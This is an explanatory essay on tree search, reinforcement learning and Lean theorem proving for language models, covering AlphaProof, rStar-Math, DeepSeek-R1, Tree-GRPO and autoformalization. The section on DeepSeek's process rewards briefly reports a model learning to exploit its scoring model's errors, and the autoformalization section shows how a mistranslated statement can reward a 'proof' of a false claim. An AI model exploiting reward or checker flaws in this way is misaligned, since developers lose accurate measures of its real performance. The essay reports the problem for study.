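A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, and a solution can run to thousands of tokens. Search programs therefore usually treat a sentence or paragraph as one move and have the model write a handful of candidates. This makes the tree shallower, but there are far more possible sentences than tokens, so the candidates cover a tiny fraction of the options. If none of them contains an idea needed to solve the problem, searching deeper from them may not help.

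Some of the candidates may also be the same move in different words. "Suppose n is even" and "let n = 2k" would be branches with separate visit counts, so the program could explore one idea twice. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces these counts with a learned estimate of how much the search has already explored similar decisions. This method outperformed strong MCTS baselines on mathematics with tools and on search tasks.

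To use tree search on text, the developer has to decide where each step ends, whereas in chess the rules define a move. Very short steps make the tree too deep to search, while with very long ones the search differs little from sampling whole attempts. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes methods that branch between reasoning steps and others that branch at the tokens where the model is most uncertain. Its own method branches where the model finishes thinking and begins its answer.

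Partial solutions are also hard to evaluate. The usual method is to have the model complete each one several times and use the share of correct answers as an estimate of its chance of success. Suppose the true chances for two partial solutions are 0.3 and 0.4. With 16 completions of each, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 0.17, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 180 completions of each. If both chances are near 0.001, nearly all the completions fail and the estimates can't distinguish the two partial solutions. A second model can learn to predict the chance of success instead, but it needs many such estimates to learn from, and its mistakes affect which partial solutions the search pursues.

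Each step of the search is also slow with a language model. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second on a machine with four chips. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter language model took 5.7 seconds for one round of search on very hard mathematics problems, and about 18 minutes for a whole tree. The comparison is rough, because the hardware differs and a round can produce several steps of text, but the gap is enormous. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that MCTS runs its simulations one after another, while the software that runs language models is most efficient when it generates many texts at once.

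### DeepSeek's failure and rStar-Math's gains

DeepSeek ran into several of these problems early in developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, used MCTS and a pre-trained value model to find answers, trained both models on the results, and repeated the process. There were so many possible texts that they capped the number of continuations from each node, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step but was hard to train, which made it difficult to improve the system over repeated rounds, the way AlphaZero improves.

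DeepSeek also tried process rewards, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scoring model's errors, and retraining the scoring model took more computation. DeepSeek concluded that the benefit was small relative to the added computation. It gives no scores for either experiment and warns that its failures don't show that the methods can't work.

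In the same month, *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported success with both techniques on a 7-billion-parameter model. Guan and colleagues used 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, the model wrote a short piece of reasoning with Python code, and the program discarded candidates whose code failed to run. Steps that often led to correct answers gained value over repeated simulations. The researchers found these values too imprecise to use as exact scores, so they trained the step-level reward model only to rank good steps above bad ones. The main model then learned to imitate the two highest-valued correct solutions to each problem. They ran this whole process four times, using the improved models to generate each new set of solutions.

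The first set of solutions came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, because the small model could not yet produce good enough data. Training on those solutions raised the small model's score on MATH from 58.8% to 69.6%. In the next three rounds, it trained on solutions that earlier versions of itself found through search, and its score reached 78.4%, above the large model's 75.3%.

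Guan and colleagues also tested whether search produces better training data than ordinary sampling. They trained one copy of the base model on solutions from the final search and another on correct solutions that a reward model picked from 32 independent attempts per problem. The model trained on search data scored 78.4% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 73.4% and 13.3% for the other. The AIME difference is only four problems out of 30. The two methods also did not use equal compute, since the final search ran up to 128 simulations on problems it had not yet solved and built several trees for some of them.

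rStar-Math's best-known result is 90.0% on MATH, above o1-preview's 85.5%, but it depends on running the search again when answering, with 64 solutions per problem. Without search, the trained model scores 78.4%. DeepSeek also found that MCTS can help at answering time when paired with a pre-trained value model, so the two reports partly agree. They differ on whether search can keep improving the model through training. rStar-Math's gains from training are real but much smaller than those in its 90.0% result.

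### Comparisons at equal compute

Both of the following experiments put a tree inside RLVR and compare it with ordinary attempts on the same budget.

Wu and colleagues started from an Nvidia model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already received about 24,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Their method, DeepSearch, builds trees for problems that the model solves less than 25% of the time. It compares all the unfinished branches in a tree and extends the most promising one, where AlphaZero would start again from the top. Steps on a path to a correct answer gain value, and later steps gain more. If no answer is correct, the program lowers the values along the wrong solution that the model wrote with the most confidence. Each step's advantage is its own value minus the average result in the tree. Wu and colleagues report these average scores on six mathematics tests:

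| Further training | GPU hours | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70 |
| Ordinary attempts | 326 | 61.78 |
| Ordinary attempts, longest run | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch | 330 | 62.95 |

At almost equal compute, DeepSearch finished 1.17 points ahead of ordinary training, and nearly six times as much ordinary training did not close the gap. The gain depended on several changes to the values, the advantages and the choice of branches, which raised the score from 60.27% in the first version, worse than the starting model, to 62.95%. Wu and colleagues report every version on the same six tests, so some of the final margin may come from picking the version that did best on them. They also tried only one model.

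Ji and colleagues use a simpler tree for agents, which are models that act in several turns. Their agents query a search engine before answering a question, and each step in the tree is a thought, a query and its results. Their method, Tree-GRPO, first has the model make a few complete attempts, then has it continue in a new way from randomly chosen steps. (Wu and colleagues use the same name for their training objective, but the methods are different.) Tree-GRPO isn't MCTS because it has no value estimate to guide the search. It also avoids most of the waiting, because many continuations can run at once.

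Suppose the model makes two complete attempts and the program adds two branches to each. A branch starts halfway through an attempt on average, so the four branches use about as much compute as two complete attempts. The model therefore produces six attempts with about the compute of four.

The branches also help show which steps mattered. Suppose two attempts share their first three steps and only one succeeds. When the two are compared, the shared steps get equal credit and blame, which cancel out, so training on this comparison affects only the steps after the branch. Tree-GRPO adds this comparison within each tree to the usual one across all attempts at the question.

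Ji and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered questions that need several pieces of information. The budget is expressed as the equivalent number of complete attempts per question, and the tree column shows the result for the best tree arrangement they tried at each budget.

| Budget | Ordinary attempts (%) | Tree-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
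| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

Tree-GRPO's advantage over ordinary attempts is largest when the budget is very small, but it persists at larger budgets. Tree-GRPO with a budget of four beat ordinary attempts with a budget of sixteen. At a budget of four, the extra attempts alone raised the score from 31.8% to 33.8%, and comparisons within trees added another 3 points. On questions that usually need only one search, the lead shrank from 3.2 points at the smallest budget to 0.5 at the largest, probably because there are few steps to distinguish.

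The gains were also smaller for larger models. With 14 billion parameters, Tree-GRPO scored 45.3% and GRPO 41.8%, but GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses ordinary attempts, reached 44.2%. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* likewise notes that tree-based training can bring only modest gains over GRPO-style methods. So trees can make better use of a fixed budget, especially a small one, but these experiments don't show that they produce sustained improvement like AlphaZero's.

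### Search within the chain of thought

A model can also search without an outside program, by trying an approach in its chain of thought, backtracking when it fails, and trying another. DeepSeek reports that R1 learned to do this when trained with outcome rewards. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

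O1-style training, at least in the form that DeepSeek published, reinforces this in-text search. An outcome reward reinforces the dead ends in a successful chain of thought along with the approach that worked. The reward doesn't specifically target search, but if backtracking leads to more correct answers, the model does more of it. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, learns the moves that a search recommended and still needs the outside program to run the next search. Training on the best paths from a tree, as in rStar-Math, also leaves out the branches that failed, though Guan and colleagues saw the model change course within a path.

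With in-text search, the model can read its failed attempts and use what went wrong, whereas the branches of an ordinary search tree share only visit counts and values. In-text search also doesn't need anyone to define a step or train a value model. But the model has to manage the search itself, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model sometimes gets trapped in a faulty line of reasoning. Starting again independently then helps. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt. With 64 attempts, at least one was correct on 90.0% of problems, and the most common answer was correct on 86.7%.

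The two forms of search can therefore work together, but the results so far favour in-text search as the main thing to train. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from R1's written reasoning scored 92.8% on MATH and 55.5% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt. With 64 search solutions, rStar-Math's model of the same size scored 90.0% and 53.3%. So a small model can reach this level without an outside search, though the comparison doesn't settle which method is better, because R1 was a far stronger teacher and its chains of thought are long.

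### Where explicit search should help

An outside search helps most when a program can check partial work with little compute. In the earlier example of a 50-step task with 90% reliability per step, a model making independent attempts writes about 9,700 steps for each success. If a checker rejected every wrong step immediately, the model would write only about 56. But if the program can check only finished work, the search can't tell which branches are better, and a tree saves little beyond the text that its branches share.

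Search also works better when each position has few distinct moves, because a handful of candidates is then likely to include a good one. It also needs a value estimate that a model can learn, because even a valid step may not lead to a solution. Chess meets all of these conditions. Mathematics in ordinary English meets them poorly, and rStar-Math's code check only partly helps, since code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

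Formal proofs are much closer to chess. Lean can check each step as the model writes it, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses tree search over proof steps. But the number of possible steps is still large, and a step that Lean accepts may not bring the proof any closer to completion, so the search still depends on a good value estimate.

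## Training on complete formal proofs

In November 2024, Demski suggested rewarding a tree search for finding complete formal proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof already did nearly that, and had solved three problems from that July's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Other developers have since trained language models to reason in words and then write a whole proof for Lean to check.

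### A small proof in Lean

For example, a Lean proof can show that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies".

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement and the other four are the proof. A goal is whatever remains to be proved at a given moment. Each command is a tactic, which closes a goal or turns it into simpler ones.

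| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `intro P Q h` | Assumes P ∧ Q and names the assumption h | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Splits the "and" into its two halves | Q and P, separately |
| `exact h.right` | Proves Q from the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.left` | Proves P from the first half of h | None |

If the third tactic were `exact h.left`, Lean would report an error there, because the first half of h proves P and the goal is Q. The two tactics before it would still be valid. Longer proofs also use Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain, and more powerful tactics such as `linarith`, which can prove a goal that follows from linear inequalities.

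Tactics are programs and can have bugs, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. They build a complete record of the argument, which a separate part of Lean, the kernel, then checks. If the kernel accepts the record, the theorem follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel is sound. Acceptance does not guarantee that the Lean statement means the same as the original English problem. A user can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add a convenient axiom, so a training program has to rule out both.

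### AlphaProof's search

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as playing a kind of one-player game. The position is the current list of assumptions and goals, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when no goals remain or the compute budget runs out. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as text, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.

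AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward the score. If the two parts of a goal take 3 and 7 tactics, the score from the split onward is −7. If they take 5 each, it is −5, even though the total is still ten tactics. Hubert and colleagues point out that this encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

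The search chooses branches with a version of AlphaZero's formula. The formula uses a value for each move, so the program converts the estimated number of tactics left to finish the proof, n, into γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a tactic that finishes the proof at once has a value of 1, and a tactic that starts an eleven-step finish has a value of about 0.35.

Several changes deal with the problems that text creates for tree search. Lean runs every suggested tactic, and the program discards those that produce errors. If two tactics lead to the same position, the program merges them, so different wordings of one idea don't become separate branches. The network suggests more tactics at positions the search visits often, so an idea missing from the first handful can still turn up later. When a goal splits into parts, the search prioritizes the one that looks hardest, since proving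 the easier parts is no use if another is impossible.

AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and doesn't commit to a tactic until it has a full proof. It can do this because it has no opponent and can return to any earlier position, whereas AlphaZero has to choose a move, wait for its opponent and search again.

### How the network learns

Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going through them roughly 50 times. It then trained on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position in a proof with the tactic a person used there. This taught it Lean's syntax and gave it an initial estimate of how long proofs tend to be.

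In the main stage of training, AlphaProof worked through about 80 million Lean statements, nearly all of which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. A program called the matchmaker picks each statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time over those that AlphaProof always or never solves. After each failure, it allows a longer search, up to a limit. Choosing statements this way serves the same purpose as the adjustable problem generators described earlier, but nobody has to build a difficulty setting.

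When a search succeeds, the network learns to predict the tactic the proof used at each position and the number of tactics remaining. These examples make up 90% of its training data, and the Mathlib examples make up the other 10%. The program discards failed attempts.

So AlphaProof learns nothing from an unfinished proof, even though it receives a reward of −1 for each tactic. That penalty only makes it prefer shorter proofs. A statement that it can neither prove nor disprove leaves the network unchanged, just as a group of failed attempts does in GRPO. The search makes success more likely, and each successful proof gives the network one training example per tactic.

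The main stage used about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU days, while training on Mathlib took only about 10. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of its training statements, and it needed much less search. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more simulations. AlphaZero showed the same kind of improvement, but DeepSeek failed to get it from tree search over ordinary text.

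### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that one problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

First, Google's Gemini model writes variants of the target problem in Lean, including simpler cases, generalizations, analogous problems and lemmas that might help. Another program makes systematic changes to the target's assumptions and goals. The most promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, become starting points for more variants, in up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for one target. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the target and its variants, in the same way as before, until it proves the target or runs out of compute.

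Unlike AdaBack, this method doesn't need a written solution to the target problem, because AlphaProof practises on variants of the problem that it can prove or disprove. The method depends on some of these variants falling in difficulty between what AlphaProof can already do and what the target requires.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three collections it had not trained on. The first, MiniF2F, contains high-school competition problems, and they corrected some faulty statements in it. The second has 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry. The third has 189 problems from PutnamBench, a Lean collection based on the Putnam competition. The scores are percentages of problems solved, and the compute is an average per problem.

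| Method and compute | miniF2F | Past IMO | PutnamBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplies the compute by 360 and adds 10 to 12 points on the two harder collections. Training on variants for 500 TPU days adds another 15 to 17 points, but takes 1,000 times as much compute as the 12-hour search. The table doesn't include a search with that much compute, so we can't tell how well one would have done. At 500 TPU days each, the 258 IMO problems take 129,000 TPU days, more than the entire main training stage.

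With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

### The 2024 olympiad

For the 2024 IMO, Hubert and colleagues stopped the main training and froze all the system's settings before the organizers released the problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem, because Mathlib lacked so many definitions that stating many olympiad geometry questions in Lean was impractical.

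Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions such that…". Gemini guessed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones, spending up to ten minutes on each guess. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. The guesses always included the correct answer. LGS had doubted that anyone could score answers to new questions without already knowing the correct ones. Here Lean scored the answers, but only after people had chosen the questions and translated them.

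AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, and each took two to three days of training on variants. Problem 6 was the hardest of the competition, and only five contestants solved it. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. One was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts had not managed it by the end of the first day.

AlphaGeometry 2's solution brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the proofs by the official rules and gave each one full points. The score was in the silver medal range, but the performance didn't match a silver medallist's because each of AlphaProof's solutions took far longer than contestants get for the whole competition.

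### Writing the whole proof at once

Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both from 2025, are language models that produce a complete proof without the outside search, mixing explanations in ordinary language with Lean code. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, note that recent systems of this kind use Lean during training to check whole proofs. The reward is then 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

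Training on complete proofs is much closer to how o1-style models train. The model can plan in words before it chooses a tactic, and the developer doesn't need a value estimate or a search program. But the model has to keep track of the goals itself as it writes, and one mistake invalidates the whole proof. AlphaProof's network, by contrast, gets an exact list of goals from Lean after every tactic.

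Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof with the best results that the developers of these models reported, using their largest budgets. Kimina-Prover Preview solved 80.7% of miniF2F and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9%. Of the 189 problems in the PutnamBench subset, they solved 3 (1.6%) and 10 (5.3%), while AlphaProof solved about 53 with two minutes of search per problem. The miniF2F scores aren't strictly comparable, because AlphaProof used the corrected version. The PutnamBench gap is too wide to explain that way, but it doesn't show how much tree search contributed, because the systems also differ in training data and compute.

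Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In results Kim and Yun collected for older 7-billion-parameter models, doubling the attempts from 32 to 64 typically added about one point on miniF2F. Goedel-Prover-SFT, for example, went from 56.9% to 57.9%. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 48.8% with 64 attempts and 55.0% with tree search and a budget of 3,200. Kim and Yun warn that the two budgets are not directly comparable, since the first is a number of whole proofs and the second is a number of search steps.

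Progress on PutnamBench has been very fast since then. When Tsoukalas (2024) introduced the collection to other Lean users in July 2024, the methods tested had together solved 1 of its 640 Lean problems. In December 2025, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), the company's prover solved 637 of 672, while the previous best on the leaderboard was 462 of 660. Logical Intelligence raised its score to 668 two weeks later. On August 25, 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reported that the prover had solved all 672.

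Aleph took an average of about six hours, 2,538 calls to Lean and $74 per proof, and the most expensive proof cost $1,469. Problems that it failed to solve for $100 got another run with a limit of $300 and then, if necessary, one with a limit of $1,000. The last few needed a further run after that. These figures come from Logical Intelligence, the company that built Aleph, but anyone with Lean can check a published proof. It is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the company says that it fine-tuned Aleph to prove properties of computer code but doesn't describe the training method or the reward.

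Off-the-shelf agents have also become quite good at writing formal proofs. The quantitative finance firm G-Research tried what it called decidedly simple ways of having AI agents write proofs in Lean. Its paper *The Three Horsemen* (2025) reports that the best of these solved 213 PutnamBench problems, enough for about third place on the leaderboard in December 2025.

Most PutnamBench problems are also old, and language models may have seen their published English solutions. The December 2025 competition was a cleaner test because its problems were new. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's multi-agent system proved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other 4 over the following days. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens.

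Because PutnamBench can no longer separate the best systems, attention is moving to harder problem sets. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* is meant for problems that are hard but usually not open, preferably with a published proof in ordinary language. In early September 2026, Axiom Math's prover led the leaderboard with 264 problems solved.

### Splitting a proof into lemmas

The proofs these newer systems find are long. Aleph's proofs average 924 lines and contain about 18 separate lemmas and theorems. A lemma is a smaller result used to prove a larger one. In Lean, a prover can state a lemma, have it checked separately and then use it as a single step.

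This makes the reward much less sparse than when only complete proofs earn it. In the earlier example of a 50-step proof with each step right 90% of the time, a whole proof takes about 194 attempts on average. Suppose the proof splits into five lemmas of ten steps. An attempt at one lemma succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so each lemma takes about 2.9 attempts on average and all five take about 14. Each attempt is also only a fifth as long, so the model writes about 143 steps in total instead of 9,700.

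The saving grows with the length of the proof. Axiom Math's proof of the third problem from the 2025 competition contains 78 theorems and 1,701 tactics. If a model got each tactic right 99% of the time, it would get all 1,701 right about once in 27 million attempts. The average theorem in the proof has about 22 tactics, and the same model would get all 22 right 80% of the time.

Lemmas also give the model more to learn from. If an attempt at a whole proof gets four of five parts right, it still counts as a failure under an outcome reward. If Lean checks the parts separately, the model gets four successes and further attempts can focus on the fifth. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with reinforcement learning for this kind of decomposition. The problem variants that AlphaProof trains on include suggested lemmas and breakdowns of the target problem.

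The calculation above assumes that we already have five lemmas that are true, together imply the theorem, and are each much easier to prove than the theorem. Lean can check that the lemmas imply the theorem before they are proved, by accepting `sorry` in place of their proofs. A prover can sometimes disprove a false lemma. But the only way to test whether a true lemma is easier is to try to prove it. A model could restate the theorem as a lemma, which would be true and imply the theorem but be no easier to prove.

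A standard proof that there are infinitely many primes illustrates the difficulty. Given a number n, the proof uses the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so this prime must be larger than n. Once someone has thought of n! + 1, the rest is routine. But the goal doesn't mention n! + 1, and Lean would also accept a step that introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 2, which doesn't help.

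Searching for a good set of lemmas can use up most of the steps saved by splitting up the proof. If only one plan in 50 works and the model spends as much effort on each bad plan as on the good one, it writes about 50 × 143 ≈ 7,200 steps, not far below the 9,700 for whole proofs. Splitting up the proof shifts the difficulty from writing long proofs without error to choosing what to prove, and models get better at choosing only if they have seen enough problems where similar choices worked. This may be one reason for AlphaProof's poor results in combinatorics, where a solution often depends on an unusual construction. Another possible reason is that the program that translated its training problems also did worst in that subject.

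### Rewarding individual tactics

Lean reports where a failed proof first went wrong, but most training methods don't use this information. Kim and Yun list Leanabell-Prover-V2 (2025) among the few earlier attempts to use it. Their own experiment compares an outcome reward with a reward that also scores each tactic.

Lean checks each tactic by fixed rules, so its feedback avoids the scoring errors that the model exploited when DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1. This feedback takes almost no extra compute, because Lean has to check the proof anyway.

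Under Kim and Yun's rule, every tactic scores 1 if Lean accepts the proof. If Lean rejects it, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The program subtracts the share of successful proofs in the group from each score. It then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic, which is normally the tactic's name.

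Suppose 1 of 16 proofs succeeds, so GRPO's advantages are +3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each failure. In the successful proof, the first token of each tactic now gets about +4.81. In a failed proof, the first token gets −0.37 for tactics before the error and −0.42 from the error onwards. Training therefore makes both groups of tactics in the failed proof less likely, with a slightly stronger push against those from the error onwards. Padding a failed proof with harmless tactics doesn't help, because they also score below zero.

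The rule makes more difference when all 16 proofs fail. Every GRPO advantage is then zero, so the outcome reward provides no training signal. The tactic scores remain at −0.05 and −0.1, so the model still becomes less likely to repeat the tactics it used, especially those that caused errors, though it has no successful proof to learn from.

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 examples. Both models write Lean without a chain of thought. Each proof had to check in Lean within 15 seconds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts. ProofNet is a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems.

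| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward only | Outcome and tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

With 32 attempts, adding tactic rewards to the outcome reward improved results in all four cases, by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The gains were consistent but small, given that the standard deviations for the combined reward range from 0.3 to 0.8 points. For STP-Lean, tactic rewards alone did worse than the combination, which Kim and Yun attribute to the lack of an overall objective.

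Some of their other results raise doubts about where the gain comes from. When they spread the tactic score over all of a tactic's tokens or put it on the last token, STP-Lean solved 57.8% and 57.5% of miniF2F respectively within 64 attempts, no better than with the outcome reward alone. When they gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, which removes all information about where the error was, it still solved 58.7%. On ProofNet, the same change lowered the score by about a point. So on miniF2F, most of the improvement may come from giving extra weight to the choice of tactic, and Lean's detailed feedback may add little.

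The experiment also leaves out reasoning models, for which the question matters most. These models may write thousands of tokens of natural language before their first tactic, and Lean can't score any of those tokens. Kim and Yun leave open how to design rewards for that text.

### The forecast that no proof would succeed

AlphaProof is nearly a direct counterexample to Branwen's forecast that requiring valid Lean proofs from the start would leave no successes to learn from. It writes only Lean, with no chain of thought in ordinary language, and learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts in full. It produced its olympiad proofs about six months before Branwen made the forecast.

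But Google DeepMind rewarded the network for valid proofs only after training it on 300,000 human tactics and about 50 passes through 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The matchmaker then chose from 80 million statements, favouring those the network could sometimes solve. During a search, Lean also removed each invalid tactic as soon as the network suggested it, so the network didn't have to produce a whole valid proof by luck.

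The models in Kim and Yun's experiment had a similar head start. Both had learned from large collections of formal proofs and could already solve more than half of miniF2F within 64 attempts before the reinforcement learning began. None of these experiments tested a base model that had no practice in Lean and was rewarded only for valid proofs, so Branwen may well be right about that case. But it doesn't matter much in practice, because getting the first successes by imitating human proofs takes little compute. AlphaProof's training on Mathlib took about 10 TPU days, compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

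Branwen's own suggestion of scoring only a final proof in Lean has held up better. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 do roughly that.

In the discussion under *o1 is a bad idea*, Noosphere89 objected to sparse rewards on grounds of time and compute. AlphaProof's main training would fit into 20 days on 4,000 chips, so time was not the obstacle. But the training took substantial compute, and Hubert and colleagues think training on this scale is beyond most academic groups.

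They are also cautious about whether success in competitions will carry over to research. Competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, nearly all of them already in Mathlib, while research often requires new ones. In Lean, a prover can be rewarded for proving a theorem about an existing definition, but not for inventing a definition that turns out to be useful.

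## Where the theorems to prove come from

Training requires many theorems to prove, and Lean can check proofs but doesn't supply the theorems. AlphaProof's main training stage used about 80 million statements. Developers can take statements from human-written Lean libraries, translate them automatically from ordinary mathematics, or have a model invent them.

### Libraries written by people

Mathlib is the most dependable source, because people wrote its definitions and statements and Lean has checked its proofs. But it is small by the standards of reinforcement learning, since AlphaProof got only about 300,000 examples from it. A model already trained to imitate those proofs also learns little from being rewarded for finding them again.

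Other libraries contain statements without proofs. Google DeepMind maintains one for open problems, Formal Conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an earlier project ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements the library then had about problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that the agent resolved nine.

Expert time limits how fast such libraries can grow. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of expert annotation at tens to hundreds of dollars for each pair of an English problem and its Lean statement. At $50 each, 80 million pairs would cost $4 billion.

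### Translating ordinary mathematics

Autoformalization means automatically translating ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean. Peng and colleagues translate competition and textbook problems in four steps.

1. They turn the problem into something to prove. "Find the largest root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0" would become "Show that the largest root is 3".
2. A language model with 7 billion parameters writes a Lean statement, without a proof.
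3. Lean compiles the statement. If there is an error, the model writes a new one.
4. A second language model, the critic, compares the Lean statement with the original problem. If the meanings differ, the translator tries again.

Lean can't replace the critic, because a statement can be valid Lean and still mistranslate the original problem. Suppose the problem asks for a proof that n² − 5n + 7 is positive for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). Here are two translations, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

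```
theorem faithful (n : ℕ) : 0 < (n : ℤ) ^ 2 - 5 * n + 7 := sorry
theorem too_easy (n : ℕ) : 0 < n ^ 2 - 5 * n + 7 := sorry
```

In `faithful`, Lean converts n to an integer before subtracting. In `too_easy`, it stays within the natural numbers, where any subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. At n = 3 the true value is 9 − 15 + 7 = 1, but in `too_easy` it is 0 + 7 = 7. Every value in `too_easy` is at least 7, so the proof is immediate. Proving the original statement takes a small idea, such as rewriting the expression as (n − 2)(n − 3) + 1.

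If we replace the 7 with a 6, the original claim becomes false, because the expression equals 0 at n = 2 and n = 3. But the version in natural numbers is still true. A prover would then earn a reward for "proving" a false claim, even though Lean made no mistake.

Such errors were common in 2025. Peng and colleagues had people check translations of 50 problems. With one try per problem, 38% were right. When the translator kept trying until Lean accepted the statement, 54% were right, so nearly half of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning. With the critic added, 84% were right.

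### How the critic learns to check meaning

The critic reads the problem and the Lean statement, reasons in words and gives a verdict. Peng and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 4,000 of these pairs, which experts had labelled half right and half wrong. Typical mistakes included a missing condition, a variable of the wrong type, a misplaced "for all" and a goal that differed from the question. The critic received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the expert's label and its answer had the required format. They tested critics on 250 right and 250 wrong pairs.

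| Critic | Wrong statements accepted (%) | Right statements rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before this training | 24.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, after | 14.4 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2 | 4.4 |

Training made the critic stricter, but its overall accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 87.0%. Strictness is probably worth having here, because a rejected translation just requires another attempt, while an accepted error goes into the training data.

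Repeated attempts make the remaining errors a bigger problem than the table suggests. On a sample of 500 problems, the critic accepted the first translation for 12.6%, and within 200 attempts it had accepted one for 52.8%. The problems that need many attempts are mostly those that are hard for the translator. Suppose only 1% of the translations that compile for some problem are right. Out of 1,000, the trained critic would accept about 9 of the 10 right ones and about 143 of the 990 wrong ones, so the first translation it accepted would be wrong about 94% of the time. The true figure depends on whether the critic errs as often on hard problems as on the test, but the problems near the limit of the translator's ability are bound to have the worst translations.

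Peng and colleagues used this process to build a collection of 285,957 statements. About 70% of them come from a set of olympiad problems called AOPs, and human reviewers judged 73% of a sample of those translations correct. The reviewers were strict, and the process ends with a filter that uses a stronger critic. The researchers expect this filter to remove about three quarters of the remaining errors.

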